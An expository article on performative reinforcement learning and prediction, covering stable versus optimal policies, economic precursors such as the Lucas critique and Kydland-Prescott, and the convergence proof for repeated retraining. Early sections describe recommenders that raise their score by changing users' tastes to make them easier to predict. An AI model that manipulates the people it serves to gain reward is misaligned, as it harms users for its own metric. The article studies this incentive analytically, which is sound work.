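# Performative reinforcement learning: stable and optimal policies when deployment changes the environment

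## What it means for a policy to change its own environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards how to act over a sequence of steps. Its standard theory assumes that the rules of the environment stay the same whatever the system does. Performative reinforcement learning instead studies policies that change their environment when deployed, usually because people react to them. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) named the subject and supplied most of the definitions below. It extended a framework for predictive models from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021). An example of such a model is a credit score that raises a borrower's interest rate and so makes default more likely.

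A video service might train its recommender on last month's viewing logs, deploy it, and then retrain it on this month's logs. By then the recommender has influenced the viewers in the logs. Some have left because the feed bored them, and those who stayed may have picked up tastes from it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve either by predicting better or by changing the users until they are easier to predict. A change in who the users are or in what a given user likes will show up in the next training set. This raises the questions of whether the loop ever settles and whether the recommender it settles on is any good.

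### From one environment to a family of them

The ordinary model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the environment is in some state $s$. The system takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with a transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that depends only on the present state and action. For the video service the state could be the viewer's recent history, the action the next clip, and the reward 1 if the viewer watches to the end. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of rewards, in which a reward $k$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^k$ of its face value:

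$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, r(s_k,a_k)\Big]$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a steady reward of $c$ per step gives a return of $c/(1-\gamma)$. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest return.

In this set-up, $r$ and $P$ do not depend on $\pi$, and the algorithms rely on that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this matters for policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the return. The transition probabilities affect which states the system visits, but they do not contain the policy's parameters, so they drop out of the derivative and the learner can use samples from the environment without knowing those probabilities. If the transitions do depend on the policy, that derivative is wrong. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues,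 2025) derives the two missing terms, one for the shift in rewards and one for the shift in transitions.

Mandal and colleagues replace the single MDP with a family of MDPs, one for each policy. Deploying $\pi$ produces the environment $M(\pi)$, which has its own reward function $r_\pi$ and transition probabilities $P_\pi$. The environment map is the function from $\pi$ to the pair $(r_\pi, P_\pi)$. The states, actions, discount factor and distribution of starting states stay fixed. Fixing the starting distribution seems awkward for a service whose audience changes, but a modeller can handle this by adding a dummy first state and letting the first transition draw the type of viewer. Chen and Huang (2025) note in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the map is constant.

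In the map's basic form, the same policy always brings about the same environment, whatever the company deployed before it, and the environment has finished reacting by the time the learner collects data. How reasonable this is depends on the case. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) contrasts traffic, which probably settles within hours of new route advice, with lending, where applicants may need years to work out how a bank's model treats them. To allow for slow reactions, *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets the next environment depend on the previous one as well as on the policy.

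### One value with two indices

Once the environment depends on a policy, a return needs two labels. Write $V^{\pi}_{\pi'}$ for the return of policy $\pi$ when it acts in $M(\pi')$, the environment that $\pi'$ brought about. The upper index names the policy that acts and the lower one the policy that shaped the environment. The performative value of $\pi$ is then $V^{\pi}_{\pi}$, its expected return after everyone has reacted to it. Two different policies now have a claim to be called the best:

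$$\pi_P \in \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\pi} \qquad\qquad \pi_S \in \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\pi_S}$$

The performatively optimal policy $\pi_P$ has the highest value when both indices vary together, so that each candidate acts in the environment it would itself produce. The policy $\pi_S$ is performatively stable because no candidate does better than $\pi_S$ in the environment that $\pi_S$ produced. Only the upper index varies in this comparison, so a rival policy does not receive its own performative effect, as Mandal (2026) notes in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*.

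An engineer who retrains on logs makes the second kind of comparison. She takes the users as the logs show them, finds the policy that is best for those users as if they would stay that way, deploys it, waits for the reaction and starts over. This is repeated retraining, and a stable policy is a fixed point of it. (Whether the procedure ever reaches such a point is a separate matter, which depends on how strongly the environment reacts.)

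The two-index notation comes from Perdomo and colleagues, who expressed both concepts through a single "decoupled" loss with one slot for the model that predicts and one for the model that generated the data. The order of the slots varies between papers. Perdomo and colleagues put the model that generated the data first, while Kehrenberg and colleagues put it second. Rank and colleagues' formula for stability puts the two indices of Mandal and colleagues in the wrong order, although the accompanying sentence describes the same idea.

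A small example from Mandal and colleagues separates the two concepts. There is one state and there are two actions, $a$ and $b$. If the deployed policy plays $a$ with probability $\theta$, then $a$ pays $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon\theta$ and $b$ pays $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta$, for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and ¼. One could picture $b$ as the kind of clip that viewers already like and $a$ as something unfamiliar: a little of $a$ keeps the appetite for $b$ fresh, and too much of it annoys people. Now let the acting policy play $a$ with probability $\theta$ in an environment shaped by a policy that played it with probability $\varphi$. The expected reward per step is

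$$\theta\left(\tfrac12 - \varepsilon\varphi\right) + (1-\theta)\left(\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\varphi\right) = \tfrac12 + \varepsilon\varphi\,(1-2\theta)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ this gives the following rewards per step.

| Acting policy | Environment shaped by φ = 0 | Environment shaped by φ = ¼ | Environment shaped by φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 (always *b*) | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.700 |
| θ = ¼ | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.600 |
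| θ = 1 (always *a*) | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.300 |

The performative values lie on the diagonal, where the policy that acts is also the policy that shaped the environment. A policy is stable if its diagonal entry is the largest in its column, ties allowed. Always playing $b$ is stable because every entry in the first column is 0.500. It is the only stable policy, because whenever $\varphi$ is above zero, $b$ yields more than $a$ and the best response is to always play $b$. The optimal policy is the one with the largest entry on the diagonal. Setting $\varphi = \theta$ in the formula gives $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta(1-2\theta)$, which peaks at $\theta = \tfrac14$ with a value of $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon/8$. Here that value is 0.525, compared with 0.500 for the stable policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are 5.25 and 5.00.

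Suppose the company happens to start at the optimum and then retrains. Its logs show $a$ paying 0.45 and $b$ paying 0.55. The sensible conclusion from those logs is to stop playing $a$ and collect 0.55 per step. It does so, the environment reacts, and $b$ now pays 0.50. Retraining has made things worse, and the new logs give the company no reason to go back: they contain only plays of $b$, and a few trial plays of $a$ would show it paying about 0.50 as well. (The tie also means that always playing $b$ is stable only in a weak sense. A retrainer who broke ties in favour of $a$ would jump to the bottom right corner of the table and earn 0.300.)

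Basu and colleagues split any policy's shortfall from the optimal policy into two parts. The first is what the optimal policy would gain if it acted in the present environment. The second, which the logs don't record, is what it would then gain from its own environment replacing the present one. For the policy that always plays $b$, the first part is $0.500 - 0.500 = 0$ and the second is $0.525 - 0.500 = 0.025$. Retraining can reduce only the first part. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, make the same division for predictive models. They call the two routes to a better score learning (doing well under current conditions) and steering (pushing the conditions somewhere more favourable).

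The table also shows why stability is so much easier to check than optimality. Checking stability requires only one column, which a single deployment can supply if the policy tried every action often enough to estimate each action's reward from the logs. Checking optimality requires the whole diagonal, and each further entry requires either another deployment or a trustworthy model of how people would respond. This is a large part of why the early work settled for stability. Chen and Huang regard the stable policy as merely an approximation to the optimal one, which they take to be the real goal. They are right as far as return is concerned, because by definition no stable policy can have a higher return than the optimal one. The stable policy falls short by 0.025 in this example, but how far it can fall short in general is a harder question. Neither definition takes into account whether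 the viewers are better off.

### Change within an episode and change between deployments

A policy can change its users in two ways, and only one of them requires the new framework. The other occurs within an episode, which is one run of the MDP from a starting state, such as a single viewer's evening on the service. Suppose that two cooking clips in a row make a viewer keener on a third. A modeller can include the viewer's current interest in cooking in the state and let the transition probabilities describe how each recommendation changes it. The rule by which the viewer changes stays fixed, so one ordinary MDP covers the case. An ordinary algorithm will learn to use this influence. If $\gamma$ is well above zero, it will show a clip that yields little reward now to build an interest that yields more later. Krueger and colleagues remark that reinforcement learning typically encourages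 such influence as a means to higher reward.

The other channel operates between deployments. Over some months, viewers learn that the service favours short clips and become quicker to skip, while video makers start cutting their videos to suit. A viewer with the same recorded history, shown the same clip, is now more likely to move on, so the probability of the next state has changed even though the state and action are the same. The environment map can represent this change, which a single fixed $P$ cannot, because it has a separate $P_\pi$ for each deployed policy.

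A lending example in Basu and colleagues isolates this second channel. Each applicant comes once with a credit score and the bank decides whether to lend, so no applicant can change within an episode. But the bank's approval rate shifts the average score of later applicants. A bank that picks its approval threshold for the original population gets a different average payoff from one that accounts for the shift.

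The theorems of performative reinforcement learning concern how the environment changes between deployments. They limit how much $r_\pi$ and $P_\pi$ may vary as $\pi$ varies, but not how much a given $P_\pi$ may change a user during an episode. If $r_\pi$ and $P_\pi$ are the same for every $\pi$, every optimal policy is also stable, yet it may still completely change its users' tastes within an episode. A policy's stability is therefore no evidence that it leaves users unchanged.

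The modeller partly chooses where one channel ends and the other begins. If an episode is one evening, a slow drift in a subscriber's taste happens between episodes and has to go into the map. If an episode is the whole subscription, the same drift is a sequence of ordinary transitions. In the extreme case, each deployment is a single action in a larger decision problem whose reward is the performative value. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe performative prediction this way, and Perdomo and colleagues agree that the translation is always available, but both think it discards too much information. A learner who deploys a policy sees how people behaved under it, which is far more informative than one number for the whole deployment. A method built for the larger problem would ignore that information and need a full deployment to try each action.

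### Outside drift and rational followers

Environments also change for reasons unrelated to the policy. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a crash-prediction system trained on summer data and then used in snow. Machine learning has long studied such drift, and the usual remedy is frequent retraining. The two kinds of change can look alike in a log file, but they differ once the company stops updating the policy. Under the basic model of Mandal and colleagues, the environment stays the same as long as the policy does, whereas seasonal changes continue. A fixed point is worth looking for only because the environment responds to the policy in this regular way and does not change arbitrarily. A real service will have both kinds of change, and the basic theory covers only the kind that the policy causes.

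The set-up also resembles a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best reply. Chen and Huang cast the recommender as leader and its users as followers. Mandal and colleagues map each policy to the environment's response, deliberately without assuming that anyone in the environment has a utility function or maximises one. The map can therefore cover habit, imitation and people who leave, but the model has no measure of the followers' interests. The weaker assumption also makes their problem different from the standard one in such games, which is to compute the leader's best commitment. Earlier work had shown that problem to be NP-hard for games played over many states.

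The two solution concepts still have counterparts in the game. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that the optimal policy corresponds to the leader's best commitment. Kehrenberg and colleagues, in an appendix, call the optimal policy a Nash equilibrium, but that term describes a position from which no player gains by moving alone, so it fits the stable policy better. In the one-state example, if the followers stood still, a leader at the optimal policy, $\theta = \tfrac14$, would gain by switching to $b$, from 0.525 to 0.550 per step. A leader at the stable policy, which always plays $b$, could not gain by switching.

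## Economic and sociological precursors of the idea

Economists encountered this feedback loop in forecasting long before recommender systems existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later worked with John von Neumann on game theory, argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not produce a valid economic forecast. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise his reasoning, people act on an authoritative forecast once it appears, and their actions alter the outcome. If an institute announces that wheat will be scarce next year, farmers plant more wheat and the shortage may never come. Forecasting an eclipse, by contrast, does not affect the eclipse. Morgenstern thought the difficulty was fundamental to predictions about the social world.

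### Forecasts that survive their own publication

Two replies appeared in 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on elections, where a poll can draw voters to the likely winner or rouse them to help the underdog. All three accepted that publishing a forecast changes the outcome, and they asked whether some forecast would still come true once published.

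Let the outcome be a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the leading candidate wins, and let $R(f)$ be the outcome when the forecaster publishes $f$. A forecast comes true if $R(f) = f$. Now look at the gap $R(f) - f$. At $f = 0$ it cannot be negative, because no outcome lies below 0, and at $f = 1$ it cannot be positive. If $R$ is continuous, the gap cannot get from one sign to the other without passing through zero, and where it is zero the forecast comes true. (For several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem does the same job.)

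For a numerical case, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) supplies a convenient response function. The more extreme the forecast, the closer the true probability moves to one half, as when supporters of a certain winner don't bother to vote. For a candidate whose chance would otherwise be 0.8, the function is

$$R(f) = 0.8 - 1.2\,(f - 0.5)^2$$

Publishing 0.8 lowers the candidate's chance to 0.692, so that forecast defeats itself. Publishing 0.734 brings about a chance of 0.734.

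The argument fails if $R$ can jump. Suppose that the candidate's chance is 0.8 after any forecast up to 0.7, but 0.6 after any higher forecast, because newspapers then declare the race over. No forecast comes true, since every forecast up to 0.7 is too low and every higher one is too high. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites a similar objection by Henshel, who thought continuous reactions so unlike real social behaviour that the result would rarely apply. This seems too strong for large populations. If voters have different thresholds, the total can respond smoothly even though each voter's response jumps. The objection is stronger where everyone watches the same signal, as in a bank run.

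Even when a self-confirming forecast exists, the forecaster still has to find it. An obvious method is to publish a forecast, observe the outcome and publish that outcome as the next forecast. In the first election example, this produces 0.8, 0.692, 0.756, 0.722 and so on, approaching 0.734. But the method can also fail to converge. Suppose a road is completely full if the forecast congestion is 0.3 or less and empty if the forecast is 0.7 or more, with congestion falling linearly in between. A forecast of 0.5 comes true. But a traffic service that starts at 0.55 observes 0.375, then 0.8125, then 0, and its forecasts then alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

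### Finding such forecasts, and what they may lack

Juan Carlos Perdomo returned to the problem seventy years later. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives a method that needs no continuity in the public's reaction and no prior knowledge of it. His forecaster sees a person's features $x$ (age or smoking history, say), publishes a forecast $p$ and then observes the outcome $y$. The forecasts count as valid if they pass a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of tests, where each test $c$ puts a weight on every combination of features and forecast:

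$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(x,p)\,(y-p)\,]\,\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C}$$

(This $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance for error, not the sensitivity of the environment.) With the single test $c = 1$, the forecasts only have to be right on average. With further tests, they must also be right within groups of people, a property known as multicalibration.

The method uses existing online learning algorithms that keep these weighted errors small even when an adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. A public that reacts to forecasts is no harder to handle than that adversary. The learner runs such an algorithm for $n$ rounds, keeps the forecasting rule from every round, and then draws one of the $n$ rules at random for each new case. For many useful collections of tests, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about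 four times as many observations. Ordinary learning, where forecasts have no effect on outcomes, has the same rate.

In the election with a threshold, randomising makes the forecasts match the outcomes on average. Suppose the forecaster publishes 0.70 with probability 11/21 and 0.71 otherwise. The average forecast and the average outcome are then both about 0.705, although neither forecast is accurate on its own. Anyone who kept separate records for the two forecasts would notice that the candidate wins 80% of the time after a forecast of 0.70 and 60% of the time after 0.71. The algorithms that Perdomo works out in detail handle tests that vary continuously with the forecast, and such tests treat 0.70 and 0.71 almost identically. His method therefore works even when the public reacts abruptly, but it requires the tests to be somewhat smooth.

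His setting is also narrower than Morgenstern's. Forecasts may change outcomes but not features, and each person's outcome depends only on that person's own features and forecast. This excludes drivers who each receive a personal route forecast, since one driver's delay depends on the forecasts the others received.

A forecast can pass all these tests and still be a poor one. In the 1954 set-up, a forecast that comes true has no error, but this no longer holds when outcomes are random. If an event happens with exactly the probability that the forecaster announces, an announcement of ½ makes it happen half the time, as forecast, but the average squared error is ¼, the highest possible here. An announcement of 1 makes the event certain and has no error. The forecast of ½ is still performatively stable, because no other forecast does better on a fair coin. Perdomo proves that, for yes-or-no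 outcomes and squared error, forecasts that pass suitable tests are always stable, and that some of them have the highest possible error when each forecast is judged on the outcomes it would itself produce. An announcement of 0 would be as accurate as an announcement of 1, but if the event is heart disease, patients would prefer the announcement of 0.

### The Lucas critique

In 1961 the economist John Muth built on the 1954 results by proposing the hypothesis of rational expectations. It assumes that the public's forecasts are self-confirming, meaning that people's beliefs about future prices or incomes match the true probabilities once the effects of those beliefs are included. Robert Lucas used this assumption to criticize how governments chose their policies.

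Large econometric models in the 1970s consisted of equations for consumption, investment and wages, fitted to past data. Economists compared policies by simulating each one with the same equations. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), objected that the equations summarise what people found best to do under the old policy. A new policy changes what is best for them to do, so the equations change too. A model could therefore forecast well for years and still give no useful information about the effect of a different policy.

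One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. Earlier estimates by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson treated every change in the credit as permanent, but a government fighting a recession offers the credit temporarily so that firms will buy sooner. Keeping a \$100 machine for a year costs a firm \$29 if the machine loses 15% of its value and capital costs 14% a year. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price of this year's and next year's machines by the same proportion, so the cost of keeping the machine for a year also falls by 10%, or \$2.90.

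Now suppose the credit lasts one year at a time and is absent for five years on average in between. A firm that buys during the credit pays \$90, or \$102.60 with interest, and a year later owns a machine worth \$85, because new ones cost \$100 again. Its cost for the year is \$17.60. A firm that buys without the credit faces a one-in-five chance that the credit will return the next year and lower the value of used machines, so its expected cost is \$30.70. Switching on the credit therefore lowers the cost by \$13.10 instead of \$2.90, about 4.5 times as much. Lucas derives this ratio, and one of about 7 for a credit that comes often but never lasts. He warns that both depend on firms adjusting their machinery in full within a year, and that slower adjustment would probably lower them.

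In this example, a change in policy alters only the firm's expectations, not its aim, the rate of wear or the cost of capital. Lucas proposed modelling behaviour from such invariant parts and estimating how the equations themselves depend on the policy rule. The resulting function from policy rules to behaviour serves as an environment map. It is usable only if people understand the rule, and Lucas thought that nobody could forecast the response to a series of arbitrary, unannounced decisions.

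It is less clear how much the problem matters in practice. Lucas conceded that it seldom spoils short-term forecasts, because forecasters keep refitting their equations to recent data, a form of retraining, and so track slow drift. He also pointed to exceptions, such as a tax surcharge that everyone knows to be temporary, which should change spending habits at once. Keynesian economists questioned whether the critique explained why unemployment and inflation rose together in the 1970s, and tried to test how far behaviour had shifted when policy regimes changed.

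The remedy also has a logical difficulty. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman reports an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Lucas's strategy is open to his own critique. One way to see the problem is that a government chooses its rules for reasons, and people who understand those reasons may expect a change of rule before it comes. Grossman responds by modelling the government's choice as well. An analyst who does this may forecast better, but can no longer treat the policy as something to vary at will.

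### A policymaker who takes expectations as given

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott came still closer to the modern concepts. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, consider a government that dislikes both inflation and unemployment. Unemployment falls below its natural rate $u^*$ only when inflation is higher than people expected. They leave the government's objective general, but a simple version is easy to solve. With $\pi$ now standing for the inflation rate and $\pi^e$ for the rate that people expect, let the loss be

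$$L = \tfrac12 \pi^2 + b\,\big(u^* - a(\pi - \pi^e)\big)$$

where $a$ measures how much surprise inflation lowers unemployment and $b$ is the weight on unemployment. A policymaker who takes $\pi^e$ as given sets the derivative $\pi - ab$ to zero and chooses $\pi = ab$. People can work this out, so they expect $ab$, and the surprise disappears. Unemployment stays at $u^*$ and the country has inflation for nothing. A policymaker who counts the response of expectations puts $\pi^e = \pi$ into the loss first. Only $\tfrac12\pi^2 + bu^*$ remains, and the best choice is zero inflation, again with unemployment at $u^*$.

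For $a = \tfrac12$, $b = 4$ and a natural rate of 5%, the losses are as follows.

| Actual inflation | People expect 0% | People expect 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 24 |
| 2% | 18 | 22 |

On the diagonal, where people expect the inflation they get, zero inflation gives the lowest loss. It isn't stable, however, because once people expect zero, the government can reduce its loss from 20 to 18 with a burst of inflation. Inflation of 2% is stable, since 22 is the lowest loss available when people expect 2%. Kydland and Prescott call the 2% outcome "consistent". For problems without an end date, they define a consistent policy rule as a fixed point, meaning the best rule to use now if everyone expects the same rule later. If expectations are treated as the environment, the consistent policy corresponds to the performatively stable one and zero inflation to the performatively optimal one. This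 correspondence is an inference from the definitions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss the forecasting results of 1954, but not this model, when they compare their subject with its economic precursors.

Kydland and Prescott also describe a form of repeated retraining. A government estimates a model of the economy, picks the best policy under that model, sees behaviour change, then re-estimates the model and adjusts the policy. In most of the examples they tried, this procedure converged to a policy that was consistent but suboptimal. In some economies that they did not consider implausible, it failed to converge, and trying to stabilise the economy made it less stable.

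The company in the recommender example gets a bad outcome because it retrains on its logs as if its users were fixed. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker may understand the whole economy and still end up at 2%, because people form their expectations before the government acts and know what it will then be tempted to do. They compare this to a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. Once houses stand there, building dams becomes the best policy, and people build because they foresee this. The remedy for both the economy and the flood plain is a binding rule. A company that knows its environment map could calculate the optimal policy, but it would need some of the same restraint to keep it, because switching to another policy would improve its results until users reacted.

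### Reflexivity and the option-pricing formula

Sociologists and investors described similar loops without the equations, often under the name of reflexivity, and their claims differ in strength. The sociologist Robert K. Merton popularised the self-fulfilling prophecy. In his definition, quoted in *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024), a false belief about a situation leads to behaviour that makes the belief true. The usual example is a rumour that ruins a sound bank. Merton requires the belief to be false at first, whereas the forecasters of 1954 sought a statement that would be true once published, regardless of what had been true before.

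In *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), the financier George Soros argued that market prices affect the conditions they are supposed to reflect. For example, banks lend against property, the lending raises property prices, and the higher prices seem to justify more lending. Contrary to the hope behind the fixed-point theorem, Soros denied that such a loop has to settle at an equilibrium. It may instead feed a boom until the boom collapses.

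In *An Equation and its Worlds*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2003) studied the history of the Black-Scholes formula, which Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973 and Robert C. Merton (an economist, not the sociologist) helped to derive. The formula gives a price for an option, such as the right to buy a share at a set price by a certain date. Every input is easy to look up except the share's volatility, which traders have to estimate. Traders can also run the formula backwards to find the volatility implied by an option's observed price. If the formula is right, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should imply the same volatility.

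Black and Scholes found that prices in the small New York options market fit their formula only approximately, and a student of Scholes found a worse fit on the Chicago exchange that opened in 1973. By the second half of the 1970s, the discrepancies in Chicago had become too small to matter economically. MacKenzie attributes this partly to traders who used the formula. Black sold sheets of theoretical prices, which traders used to find pairs of options on the same share whose relative prices differed from the formula's. They sold the relatively expensive option and bought the relatively cheap one, which pushed prices towards the formula.

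The formula also helped to make its own assumptions more realistic. It assumes, for instance, that traders can borrow freely to buy shares, which American rules prevented. Regulators later exempted options dealers from these rules if their shareholdings stayed close to the hedge the theory prescribed. MacKenzie calls the effect "incomplete and historically specific". In a related study, *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory*, he and Yuval Millo also insist that it has limits.

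According to *Recovering Stochastic Processes from Option Prices*, tests from the early years of exchange trading more or less supported the model, but since the crash of October 1987, options on the S&P 500 index have implied clearly different volatilities at different exercise prices. In a newspaper article reposted by the website Today in the Markets, MacKenzie describes how the economist Mark Rubinstein repeated his earlier tests after the crash and found this discrepancy.

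MacKenzie (2006), in *Is Economics Performative?*, uses "counterperformativity" for cases in which using a theory makes the world less like the theory, and suggests portfolio insurance as a possible example. Investors who used this technique, which came from option theory, sold as prices fell to limit their losses. When many of them sold at once, prices could drop much more abruptly than the theory assumed.

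Other historians of finance have questioned how much of the early fit the formula caused. Mixon (2009) compared option prices from before the formula with those of the twenty-first century and found the same qualitative patterns in both, including the unequal implied volatilities. Prices did fall much closer to the model's level, but the fall was visible as soon as the Chicago exchange opened, so the exchange itself may have caused much of it. Chambers, in *Commodity Option Pricing Efficiency before Black, Scholes and Merton*, found that commodity options between the world wars were no more mispriced than modern ones. Both findings suggest that prices could come near the formula's values without it. MacKenzie's narrower claim could still be true, because a comparison of two distant eras cannot rule out that traders with price sheets removed the unequal volatilities for a decade in between.

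If MacKenzie is right, the episode is also hard to reconcile with the basic environment map, in which the same deployed rule always produces the same environment. Traders used much the same formula in 1980 and 1990, but prices behaved differently.

### Algorithms, rates and conditions

Performative prediction uses the economists' idea of a fixed point in a different setting. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the economists of 1954 studied one central forecast of one aggregate number, while a machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and people may change their features as well as their outcomes. The model also comes from a limited family, so it may not predict perfectly even when nobody reacts, and a stable model need not be optimal.

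The newer theory also explains more about how to reach a fixed point. Continuity was enough to prove that a self-confirming forecast exists, but as the road example shows, it doesn't guarantee that a forecaster who keeps updating will reach one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges under a general condition that limits how strongly the population may react. Under this condition, each round brings any two candidate models closer together by at least a fixed factor, which the learner can use to calculate how many rounds are enough for a given accuracy.

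## Why retraining a predictor can settle down

Perdomo and colleagues proved their convergence result for predictive models, which have no states or actions to keep track of, only data and a measure of error. A model here is a list of parameters $\theta$, such as the weights that a bank puts on an applicant's income and debts. Once the bank deploys the model, it sees data points $z$ (an applicant's features and whether she later defaults) from a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that depends on the model. This distribution map is the counterpart of the environment map. A loss function $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on a data point. Retraining replaces $\theta$ with the model that has the lowest average loss on the data that $\theta$ brought about:

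$$G(\theta) = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\varphi)$$

In this notation, a performatively stable model is one with $G(\theta) = \theta$.

### Measuring the reaction

To measure how strongly people react to a change in the model, Perdomo and colleagues compare two distributions by their Wasserstein distance $W_1$, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, $W_1$ is the shortest average distance over which someone has to carry the grains to turn one pile into the other. If every applicant reports an income \$100 higher than before, the distance is 100. It is also 100 if one applicant in a hundred reports \$10,000 more and the rest change nothing. The distribution map has sensitivity $\varepsilon$ if, for every pair of models,

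$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\, \|\theta - \theta'\|$$

For example, suppose a website publishes an estimate $\theta$ of a city's average monthly rent, in thousands of dollars, and landlords ask for more when the estimate is higher. The average rent then becomes $1 + 0.5\,\theta$. If all rents shift by the same amount, the sensitivity is 0.5.

The website minimises squared error, so its best new estimate is the average it has just observed, which gives $G(\theta) = 1 + 0.5\,\theta$. Starting from 0, it publishes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The distance from 2 halves in every round, so the estimates tend to 2, which is the estimate that comes true once published.

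### The theorem and its proof

The general result requires the loss to be strongly convex and smooth. Strong convexity with constant $\alpha$ means that the loss, plotted against the parameters, curves upwards at least as much as the parabola $\tfrac12\alpha\theta^2$, so its gradient grows by at least $\alpha$ for each unit of distance from the minimum. Smoothness with constant $\beta$ means that the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data point. For the squared loss $\tfrac12(y-\theta)^2$, the gradient is $\theta - y$, and both constants are 1.

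Under these conditions, Perdomo and colleagues show that

$$\|G(\theta) - G(\theta')\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\alpha}\, \|\theta - \theta'\|$$

If $\varepsilon\beta/\alpha$ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and after $t$ rounds of retraining the distance from it is at most $(\varepsilon\beta/\alpha)^t$ times the initial distance. Specialists call this a linear rate, although the distance shrinks exponentially. Ten rounds are enough to reduce the distance a thousandfold if the ratio is 0.5, and 66 are enough if it is 0.9.

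To prove the inequality, take two models $\theta$ and $\theta'$ at a distance $d$ from each other and retrain both.

1. By the definition of sensitivity, the two data distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon d$.
2. The new model $G(\theta')$ is the best one for the data from $\mathcal{D}(\theta')$, so the average gradient at that point is zero. Now keep the model at $G(\theta')$ but replace the data with data from $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. The data points move by at most $\varepsilon d$ on average, and each unit of movement changes the gradient by at most $\beta$. The average gradient at $G(\theta')$ is therefore now at most $\beta\varepsilon d$ in size.
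3. On the data from $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the average gradient is zero at $G(\theta)$ and grows by at least $\alpha$ per unit of distance from there. Since it is at most $\beta\varepsilon d$ at $G(\theta')$, the two new models are at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\alpha$ apart.

(The second step assumes that the best model does not lie on the edge of the permitted range. The full proof also handles that case.)

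A change of $d$ in the model moves the data by at most $\varepsilon d$, and the new optimum moves at most $\beta/\alpha$ times as far as the data. If $\varepsilon\beta/\alpha$ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem applies. Each change of model is at most $\varepsilon\beta/\alpha$ times as large as the last, so the sequence of models converges, and retraining leaves its limit unchanged. No second stable model can exist, because retraining would have to bring the two closer together while leaving both unchanged.

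The bank can't meet the condition by changing the units of its parameters. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, consider doubling every parameter value. The sensitivity and the part of $\beta$ that concerns the data both halve, while $\alpha$ falls to a quarter, so the sensitivity multiplied by this part of $\beta$ and divided by $\alpha$ stays the same.

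### What goes wrong without each condition

In the rent example, $\alpha = \beta$, so the condition is that the slope lies between $-1$ and 1. Changing the slope shows what happens at and beyond that threshold.

| Average outcome after forecast θ | Stable forecast | Repeated retraining from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 0.5θ | 2 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, … |
| 1 + θ | none | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, … |
| 1 + 1.5θ | −2 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125, … |
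| 1 − 1.5θ | 0.4 | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625, … |

With a slope of 1.5, a stable forecast still exists, but each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by 1.5. (The stable value is negative, which is valid in the formula but makes no sense as a rent.) With a slope of $-1.5$, people push the outcome in the opposite direction to the forecast, and retraining overshoots the stable forecast by more each time.

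The threshold is tight in the worst case. For every sensitivity at or above $\alpha/\beta$, retraining fails for some combination of population and loss, but it may still work for another population with the same sensitivity. The convergence rate is also tight in the worst case. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents the first formal lower bound, which matches $(\varepsilon\beta/\alpha)^t$. The original mean-estimation example already attains this rate when $\alpha = \beta$, because each round multiplies the error by exactly $\varepsilon$.

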